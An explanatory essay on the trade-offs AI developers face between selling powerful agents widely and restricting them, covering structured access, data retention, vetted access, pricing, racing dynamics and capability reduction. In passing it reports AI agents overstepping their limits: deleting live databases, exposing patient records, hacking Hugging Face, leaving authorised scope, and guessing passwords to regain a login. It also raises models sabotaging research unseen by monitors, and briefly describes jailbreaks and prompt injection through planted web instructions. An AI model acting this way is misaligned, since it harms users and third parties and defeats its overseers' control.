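# Selling access to powerful AI agents or to deliberately limited ones: the trade-offs for AI developers

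## What a developer sells, and what it can hold back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them to individuals, businesses and governments. They increasingly sell AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment account. The skills that make an agent worth paying for are often the same ones that make it dangerous when misused. An agent that finds flaws in a company's software so that engineers can repair them can also find those flaws for a thief. A developer with a powerful agent therefore has to decide whom to sell it to and how much of its ability to include.

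### Models, chatbots and agents

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run or alter the model. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot gives people access to the model through a conversation window, where a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

An agent adds memory and tools to the same kind of model. The model writes a tool call, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. If asked to repair a shop's checkout page, a chatbot proposes code, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages, tries again and, if its settings allow, puts the new page online. An agent's buyer pays for changes to files, accounts and websites, and some of those changes are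 much harder to correct than bad advice.

Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that the tools an agent can call define what it can do in the world. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or moving money. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures count downloads, not how often people ran the tools, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact shares. Stein also found that many tools come from publishers other than model developers, including a bank, software firms and volunteers. Customers can often connect these tools after the sale, so the model's developer does not have sole control over what the finished agent can do.

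### What the developer keeps under each form of sale

Most developers of powerful models sell the right to use a model under license, on their own or a cloud company's servers, without giving the buyer the model itself. The idea of controlled access goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, smallest version first, because it feared the model would be used for fake news and impersonation. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse by the end of the release. But each version was a download that OpenAI could not recall. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the alternative OpenAI had since adopted for GPT-3, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and customers use it remotely.

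A model is information, which people can copy and pass on, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. This approach is useful because partial disclosure works badly for technology with both good and bad uses. The recipient learns either too little to use it at all or enough to use it for any purpose. To lend the tool, the developer needs rules on who may use it and for what, and barriers that stop users from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those rules. How much of either control remains after a sale depends on the form of the sale.

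A developer keeps the most control when it sells subscriptions to an app, such as the paid plans for ChatGPT or Claude, because every request passes through its own software. It can swap the model, tighten a filter or close an account without any action by the customer. Anthropic also routinely keeps the inputs and outputs of its consumer plans.

A developer can also withdraw a model from every customer at once. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the letter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers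 got access back from 1 July. An order like this could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

Businesses often buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and use the answers in a product. The developer knows the business but not the people who use its product. Some business customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer does not store their prompts and answers.

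That promise makes misuse harder to detect, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Since June 2026 Anthropic has by default required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, and it concedes that this change creates real problems with customers. It has since loosened the rule somewhat. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible organisations a temporary exemption for the Fable models, to be followed by an arrangement in which they can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

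OpenAI hopes to avoid the choice with a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI still reserves the right to deny a specific customer zero retention on a particular model, after written notice.

A developer that sells its model through a cloud company sees less of how customers use it. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models, the developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts the developer cannot enter. According to AWS, the developer therefore cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Fable 5 was at first an exception. When it launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to agree to share their data with its developer, Anthropic, before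 they could use it. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS had replaced that condition with internal review, and nothing now goes to Anthropic.

AWS, the reseller, also polices how customers use the models. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the requests and answers flagged by a classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous content. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may suspend customers who break the terms or do not reply to its questions. Anthropic's rules therefore still apply on Bedrock, but Anthropic depends on AWS to find breaches in the stored record.

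Some buyers want a model fitted to their own work, so they supply examples for it to train on further, which is called fine-tuning. This can teach the model a house style, but it can also remove its refusals. When fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, the developer can filter out malicious examples. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) identifies this as a difference from fine-tuning at home. The developer also keeps control of the customised version, since the customer never holds its weights. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers cannot create new versions from 6 January 2027, and existing ones will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

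A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, keeps almost no control over it. It cannot see how people use the model, and releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that open release makes it harder to stop users from removing safeguards or restoring abilities that the developer had removed, and that nobody can undo the release if severe harm follows. A licence may forbid a use, but the developer has no direct way to detect breaches. Researchers have proposed technical controls, such as weights that perform well only with a secret key, though Shevlane still considers it hard to control software on other people's machines.

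A developer can also lose control by accident. Everything it keeps by licensing access depends on the weights staying secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Four options

A developer whose model is both valuable and dangerous can sell the full model widely with safeguards. These are measures, such as trained refusal, filters or account monitoring, that keep users from doing harm with the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.1, with additional safeguards that mainly concern cyberattacks and biology.

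Only approved partners can use Mythos 5.1 itself. Under this approach, called vetted access, the developer reserves a stronger or less filtered model for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* reports that OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship model with fewer guardrails for security work, to selected vendors and researchers at first. A developer can combine the two options, as Anthropic does, by selling one underlying model in two forms.

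A developer can instead sell a capability-limited system, which is unable to do some things the developer could have built it to do, rather than merely trained to refuse them. The developer might leave a dangerous subject out of the training data. It might also withhold a tool from an agent, since an agent without access to a payment account cannot pay anyone. GPT-2's small versions were a crude attempt at this. OpenAI expected them to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise means of controlling use.

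The remaining option is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model for its own work and sells only the output. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, was an early example, though not a sale. The company at first gave biologists the model's predictions for the COVID-19 virus but no access to the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get products for enterprise work, science or mathematics.

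### Unable and unwilling

Suppose someone asks a model for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. If the model lacks the skill, its code will fail, and rewording the request will not help because there is no hidden ability to bring out. If the model has the skill but has been trained to refuse, it will turn the request down. The skill is still in the weights, though, and a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, may draw it out. Another model might answer, but a separate classifier reads the exchange and blocks it, so the attacker also has to get past a system he cannot switch off.

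The user doesn't get an exploit in any of the three cases, but the cases differ if the weights leak or a customer has a legitimate need for one. Whoever has the leaked weights can train the refusal away and run the model without the classifier. A missing skill is still missing, although someone with enough expertise and data might train it back in. If a hospital's security team wants to test the hospital's own network, blocking its request is a false positive. The developer can fix that by lifting the classifier for that customer, but it can't do the same if the model never learned the skill.

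It is also not always clear which requests to block. Security engineers ask models to read code and fix its flaws every day. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that apparently prompted the June order against Fable 5 consisted of little more than making that request about a particular body of code.

### Misuse and unwanted action

Misuse is harm that a user intends. An agent can also do harm that its user didn't want, either by mistake or because training gave it a tendency to act against instructions. Stein cites agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

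A measure against one of these dangers may do nothing about the other. A filter for exploit requests will let through a request for routine database maintenance, however the agent then carries it out. By checking customers, the developer learns who is asking but very little about how the agent will behave. An agent that asks for confirmation before each payment lets an honest customer catch an error, but a fraudster will just confirm. Removing a tool can reduce both dangers, but honest customers then lose whatever they wanted it for.

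Some attacks are hard to classify. An outsider can turn an agent against its customer by planting instructions on a web page the agent will read. Stein treats this as misuse, since the attacker means harm. But vetting customers is no defence against these attacks, because the customer is the victim rather than the attacker.

A developer that keeps a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the agent itself can still do harm. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that a developer that does not trust its controls enough to sell a model should trust them even less when the same model helps build its successor. If monitors cannot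 catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon, he reasons, they will not catch one sabotaging its developer's research.

That argument is persuasive when the weakness is in the monitoring or in the model's own behaviour. It is less persuasive when the worry is that a determined customer will reword a request until something works, because a company has fewer engineers than customers and knows who its engineers are.

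## How revenue and competition push towards selling the strongest agent widely

A developer commits most of the money for a model before it knows how dangerous the model will be. It signs contracts for chips and data centres years ahead, then trains the model for weeks or months before it can test the finished agent. If tests show that the agent is very good at breaking into computers, the developer has to decide whether to sell it while those contracts are running, and often while a rival is about to release something similar.

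### Fixed costs and metered sales

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed the prospectus for a stock market listing. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting charge, recorded because notes that Anthropic had sold to raise money, which convert into shares, rose in value with the company. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

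Anthropic's commitments are far larger. Since late 2025 it has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The total nearly doubles with contracts that it can still cancel or has only planned, which probably explains Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion. Even $417 billion equals more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. One supplier, SpaceXAI, will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all the capacity Anthropic ordered. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives December 2026 as the date for full delivery. Three months of those charges would equal more than half of Anthropic's revenue from July to September.

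Customers mostly pay by use, so a developer that holds a model back loses whatever they would have spent on it, while its infrastructure costs stay the same. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it could run short of cash, or even default on its financing, if growth slows while its infrastructure costs stay fixed. A developer can still use its chips to run older models or do research, so it doesn't lose everything it spends on them.

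OpenAI is still private and publishes less. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, when the figure reported in August was more than $40 billion. That is a large jump for six weeks, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030.

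Anthropic, at least, could keep a model off the market for months without missing a payment. According to Mowshowitz, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its listing. The longer-term problem is harder, because contracts of this size make sense only if sales keep growing very fast, and so far each new model has brought in much of the growth.

### Short leads and the newest model

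Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before it filed. This partly reflects Anthropic's release schedule, since a developer that replaces its models every few months will earn most of its money from new ones whatever customers prefer. Vercel, a platform through which software developers reach many companies' models, provides better evidence. Open-weight models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, but nearly two-thirds of the spending went to Anthropic. Customers there send routine work to cheap models and pay much more for tasks where they want a stronger one.

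The strongest model usually loses its lead quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, with the median model leading for about seven weeks. Epoch also estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A developer that restricts its best model for two months before selling it may therefore find that a competitor already has a better one.

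Older models lose value quickly too. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that relies on its previous model while it tests the new one sells in the part of the market where prices fall fastest.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which gives some idea of what a few weak months can cost a developer. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, and partly to the data retention that Anthropic required for Fable. He expected a recovery because Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was again the best model on sale. Customers evidently switch within a quarter, but Anthropic still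 added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue during what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers what might go wrong, and it risks lawsuits if it leaves out something important. Anthropic's list of risks takes up nearly a third of its 335-page IPO filing. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock market listings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose many risks. An entry on the list is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought something could happen, but gives little indication of how likely they thought it was.

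Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic conceded its safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster. The company also warned of effects on revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes the example it gave, in which Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month so it could first make its weights harder to steal. NDTV Profit adds that the company told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will spot every ability it ought to restrict.

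Anyone who bought the shares therefore had notice that Anthropic might withhold a product. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, the core business plan is to use Anthropic's models to build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

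Outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic to sell its strongest agent widely. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Investors can still sell their shares, and a low share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

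Investors have not punished restraint so far. Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% at the opening, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they closed 15.9% up.

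The rise may have had little to do with the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also read in the prospectus about a delay of more than a month, which the post takes to be the same delay. A single day's trading shows little more than that shareholders did not panic.

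### A pricing example

Suppose a developer has 100 possible customers for an agent. Ten are specialists, such as security firms, that would pay up to 100 for the full agent and up to 40 for a limited version without its most dangerous skills. The other ninety are ordinary businesses that would pay up to 50 for the full agent and up to 45 for the limited one. For now, this example ignores the cost of running the agent.

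If the developer sells only the full agent, its best price is 50. All 100 customers buy at that price, so the developer earns 5,000. At a price of 100, only the 10 specialists would buy, and it would earn 1,000. If the developer sells the limited agent at 45 and the full one at 100, the 90 ordinary businesses buy the limited agent, which brings in 4,050. The specialists buy the full one, which brings in 1,000, because the limited agent is worth less than 45 to them. The developer then earns 5,050 in total.

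Here the developer earns slightly more by limiting what most customers get, because it collects an extra 50 from each of the ten specialists and gives up 5 on each of the ninety businesses. If the limited agent sells at a price *p*, the developer earns 90*p* + 1,000. This matches the 5,000 from selling everyone the full agent when *p* is about 44.4. Limiting the agent therefore earns more only if it removes less than about 11% of the agent's value to an ordinary business.

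If a rival starts selling an equally good full agent to anyone at 47, specialists will no longer pay 100, so the developer has to match the rival's price. An ordinary business that buys from the rival pays 47 for an agent worth 50 to it and gains 3. To offer as good a deal, the developer has to sell the limited agent, worth 45 to that business, at 42.

| | Ninety ordinary businesses | Ten specialists | Revenue |
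|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, full agent for all | full at 50 | full at 50 | 5,000 |
| No rival, two versions | limited at 45 | full at 100 | 5,050 |
| Rival at 47, full agent for all | full at 47 | full at 47 | 4,700 |
| Rival at 47, two versions | limited at 42 | full at 47 | 4,250 |

The table assumes that customers stay with the developer when the two offers are equally good. Limiting the agent earned the developer an extra 50 when it had no rival, but costs it 450 once the rival arrives. The loss would be the same if the rival charged less. If the rival charged 30, the limited agent would sell at 25, and the developer would still give up 5 on each of ninety customers. The loss goes away only if the rival limits its agent too, or if the limited agent costs at least 5 less per customer to run.

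The pressure to sell the strongest agent depends on how much ordinary customers value the dangerous skill. An accountancy firm would hardly notice if its agent knew nothing about growing viruses, so the limited version might sell at nearly the full price. But software companies pay every day for skill at finding flaws in code, so competition should push harder against limits on hacking skills than against limits on biology.

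A high price is not a safeguard either, because in the example anyone with 100 to spend gets the full agent, and a criminal group may well have the money. If checking each specialist's identity and purpose costs more than 5, the developer loses the whole gain from selling two versions.

### Damaged goods

Companies sold deliberately worsened products long before AI, for purely commercial reasons. One case in *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) is a cheaper IBM laser printer that was essentially the company's standard model with added instructions that made it pause, cutting its speed from ten pages a minute to five. IBM did this extra work so that it could keep charging the full price to customers who would pay it and still sell to those who would not.

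Deneckere and McAfee found that also selling a limited version can leave nobody worse off when the seller would otherwise price some customers out. Suppose the ninety businesses valued the full agent at only 9 and the limited one at 8. Without a limited version, the developer would sell only to the specialists, at 100, and earn 1,000. With a limited version at 8, the specialists could buy that instead and come out 32 ahead, so the developer would have to lower the full agent's price to 68 to keep them. It would then earn 680 from the specialists and 720 from the businesses, for a total of 1,400. The specialists would pay less, and the businesses would get an agent they would otherwise have gone without.

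In the original example, selling two versions hurts the specialists, who used to pay 50 for an agent worth 100 to them and now pay 100. The developer gains only 50 of the 500 they lose. The other 450 is lost because ninety businesses now have a slightly worse agent. A limit like this is worth having only if it prevents harm to other people, and neither the developer's revenue nor the customers' willingness to pay includes that harm.

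A developer limiting an agent for profit would also choose different limits from one trying to prevent misuse. IBM slowed the printer down because demanding customers cared about speed. A developer concerned with misuse has to remove the capabilities attackers would use, whether or not that separates rich customers from poor ones. If a company presents a weaker version as a safety measure, outsiders cannot tell from its prices alone whether its motive was safety or profit.

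### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher kind of competition, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Taking care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

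A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by a distance *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the other team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, because that is its chance of a safe victory. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The other team will overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which is true when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its place only if its safety level is at most *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that maximum is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.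 Doubling the lead lowers that chance to 60%.

Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to success than skill does. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows exactly how close its rival is can work out how much care it has to give up to compete.

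The link between short leads and low safety also applies to the market for agents, but much of the rest of the model fits badly. The model describes a single race in which the winner takes everything, whereas developers sell month after month, several earn billions at the same time, and one that falls behind can recover, as Anthropic did in September. In the model's terms, this means low enmity, which gives developers more room to be careful. Customers harmed by an unsafe agent can also switch to another developer, while the model has no repeat purchases.

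The market gives developers less reason to avoid harm than the model does. A disaster in the model ruins the teams that caused it, but when a thief uses an agent to rob a bank's customers, most of the loss falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. The model would fit the market much better if AI systems began to build their own successors, because an early lead might then grow instead of lasting seven weeks.

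Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies can also compete to be safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that cost little to copy, such as publishing test results. Holding back a product that rivals are selling costs far more, and the risk of losing a few recruits may not outweigh the lost revenue.

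### Rivals in the written rules

Developers have published policies stating which safeguards a model needs before they will train or release it. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

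The change is close to what the racing model predicts, because a company can pause and keep its place only if it has a long lead. Since the median lead lasts about seven weeks, a policy that requires a pause only when the company has a long lead will often not require one. In a list of grievances against Anthropic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin describes the new version as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, as it did in November, but its policy no longer obliges it to do so when rivals are close.

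Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements in a field if another developer releases a highly capable system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change will not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

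Such a clause is reasonable if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, because withholding it then prevents little harm and still deprives honest customers of it. But this argument works only if the other model really is as capable and as easy to misuse, and a company that is losing customers has an incentive to believe that it is. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak, because if several companies each stay only slightly more careful than the least careful one, they can all loosen their safeguards over time.

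Anthropic's clause covers whether to continue developing a model, while OpenAI's covers how much protection a model needs. Under either clause, a less careful competitor's decision can change what a more careful company requires of itself.

### Sales that companies gave up

Competition does not always decide the matter, since both companies have turned away paying customers. Citing Amodei's defence of Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that the company refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control and held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote that this delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's examples, which also include very aggressive filtering of questions about biology, involved substantial sacrifices, but adds that in several cases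 other considerations had forced the decision.

A company that is behind its competitors does not always release its next model. OpenAI's clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but halted. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the halt to 28 September, after OpenAI researchers had voiced safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made the decision six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, when the pressure to respond with a stronger model must have been considerable.

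The risk in that case was that the agent would take unwanted actions. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, and its buyers are among the first to suffer. This gave the developer some commercial reason to be cautious. That reason is weaker when the buyer is a criminal and the agent does exactly what the buyer wants.

OpenAI also stayed in the market while it withheld Astra, selling GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model of the same generation, at about a fifth of Astra's cost. If the price to customers falls by the same proportion, Sol needs five times as much use to bring in the same revenue. But a smaller model also takes less computing to run, and a low price attracts work for which Astra would be too expensive. A developer with a range of models can therefore withhold the top one and lose only part of its sales. Sol's buyers did not get the abilities that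 Astra had and Sol lacked, and they were the customers most likely to look at Opus 5.5.

In three cases the time between a restriction and a general sale is reasonably clear.

| Restricted model | Restriction began | Model on general sale | General sale began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, vetted partners only | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, selected organisations first | GPT-6 Astra | planned for "the coming days" | a few |
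| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, release shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 50 |

None of these restrictions kept a comparable model off general sale for much more than two months. The intervals don't reliably measure competitive pressure, though, because the rows describe different situations. Fable 5 was a later model than Mythos Preview and came with extra safeguards. OpenAI never sold GPT-6.1 Astra and replaced it with a successor. The company was opening access to GPT-6 Astra in stages, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Developers may have ended restrictions because safeguards improved or because they worried about rivals, and the dates don't show which.

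The starting points are also partly a matter of choice. Amodei counts from February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so he gets four months rather than the table's 63 days. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 after only three days on sale because of the US government's June order, which was unrelated to competition.

Anthropic is now testing the claim further. Besides delaying pretraining, it has put off the general release of some of its strongest models until it can better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei calls the delays costly in the essay. He considers even six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The nonprofit METR, which studied Anthropic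 from the inside, estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

Tech Trenches is unimpressed by the postponement, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it argues that the company postponed future revenue while releasing the products that earn money this quarter on time. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

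That criticism fits the economics of the business. A developer can postpone a model that has no customers yet without breaking a contract or immediately losing customers to a competitor. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies already use is much harder, and nearly all the examples of voluntary restraint are postponements. Some critics also consider them too short. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the November announcement but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement. No developer could slow down that much alone and expect to keep its customers.

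## Training a model to be weaker in dangerous fields

Since no developer can hold its best model back for long, Anthropic in particular has tried to build models that are safe enough to sell immediately. The aim is to keep the model from becoming good at dangerous work, or to remove that skill before the model goes on sale. A jailbreak or a stolen customer account then can't unlock the skill.

Training a model to be weaker in a dangerous field also limits what it can do on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an incident during internal use in which an early version of the model accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. An agent skilled at break-ins would have had better options, but guessing passwords takes almost no skill, so a weakened model could still try it. Weaker training reduces the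 harm an agent can do when it oversteps, but does not make it less likely to overstep.

A weaker model is commercially attractive because it needs fewer filters, so honest customers should get fewer false positives. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, is much less capable at cyberattacks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of its older Opus models. Anthropic also began selling Opus 5 without the data retention that had caused problems with Fable 5's customers.

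A weaker model may still need some filters. Anthropic deliberately did not train Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but the model still did well on CyberGym, a test in which an agent has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. According to Anthropic's system card, it succeeded on 78.8% of 1,507 tasks without filters and on 1.0% with them.

### Selling a smaller or older model

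The simplest method is to put a weaker existing model on general sale, which needs no new training. The difference in hacking ability can be large. In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and has to build an exploit for it. Sonnet 5 never managed to run code of its own choosing, an attacker's ultimate goal, in 410 attempts. Mythos 5 did so 132 times. As with GPT-2, the drawback is that a smaller model is usually worse at legitimate work too.

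A developer can also send only the risky requests to an older model. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they pass it to Opus 4.8, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

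"Lacks the ability" is too strong as a general description of Opus 4.8. Its CyberGym score is evidence against that description, and the model also produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of 250 trials against the program that runs web code in the Firefox browser. The test left out some of the browser's other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. With its own filters on, Opus 4.8 scored zero in the same test, so its safety as a fallback depends partly on those filters.

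The fallback model also gets stronger over time. On 24 July 2026, 45 days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic started sending Fable's blocked biology requests to the new Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Customers benefit from a better fallback, but anyone who deliberately triggers the filter also reaches a more capable model.

### Claude Opus 4.7

A developer would rather lower one skill and leave the others unchanged. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it put on general sale in April 2026, the week after restricting Mythos Preview to vetted partners. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not explain how.

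The model's other abilities did not visibly suffer. Anthropic reported notable gains over Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering and kept the price the same. The AI news site The Decoder reported that the score on a test of reasoning about office documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz compares the cyber results in the model's system card with those of its predecessor and Mythos Preview.

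| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (short security puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox, partial exploit | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |

Opus 4.7 is far behind Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.6 was just as far behind, and Anthropic had announced no effort to weaken that model in dangerous fields. The gap therefore can't be used to judge the effect of the reduction in Opus 4.7, especially as Mythos Preview is a stronger model in general.

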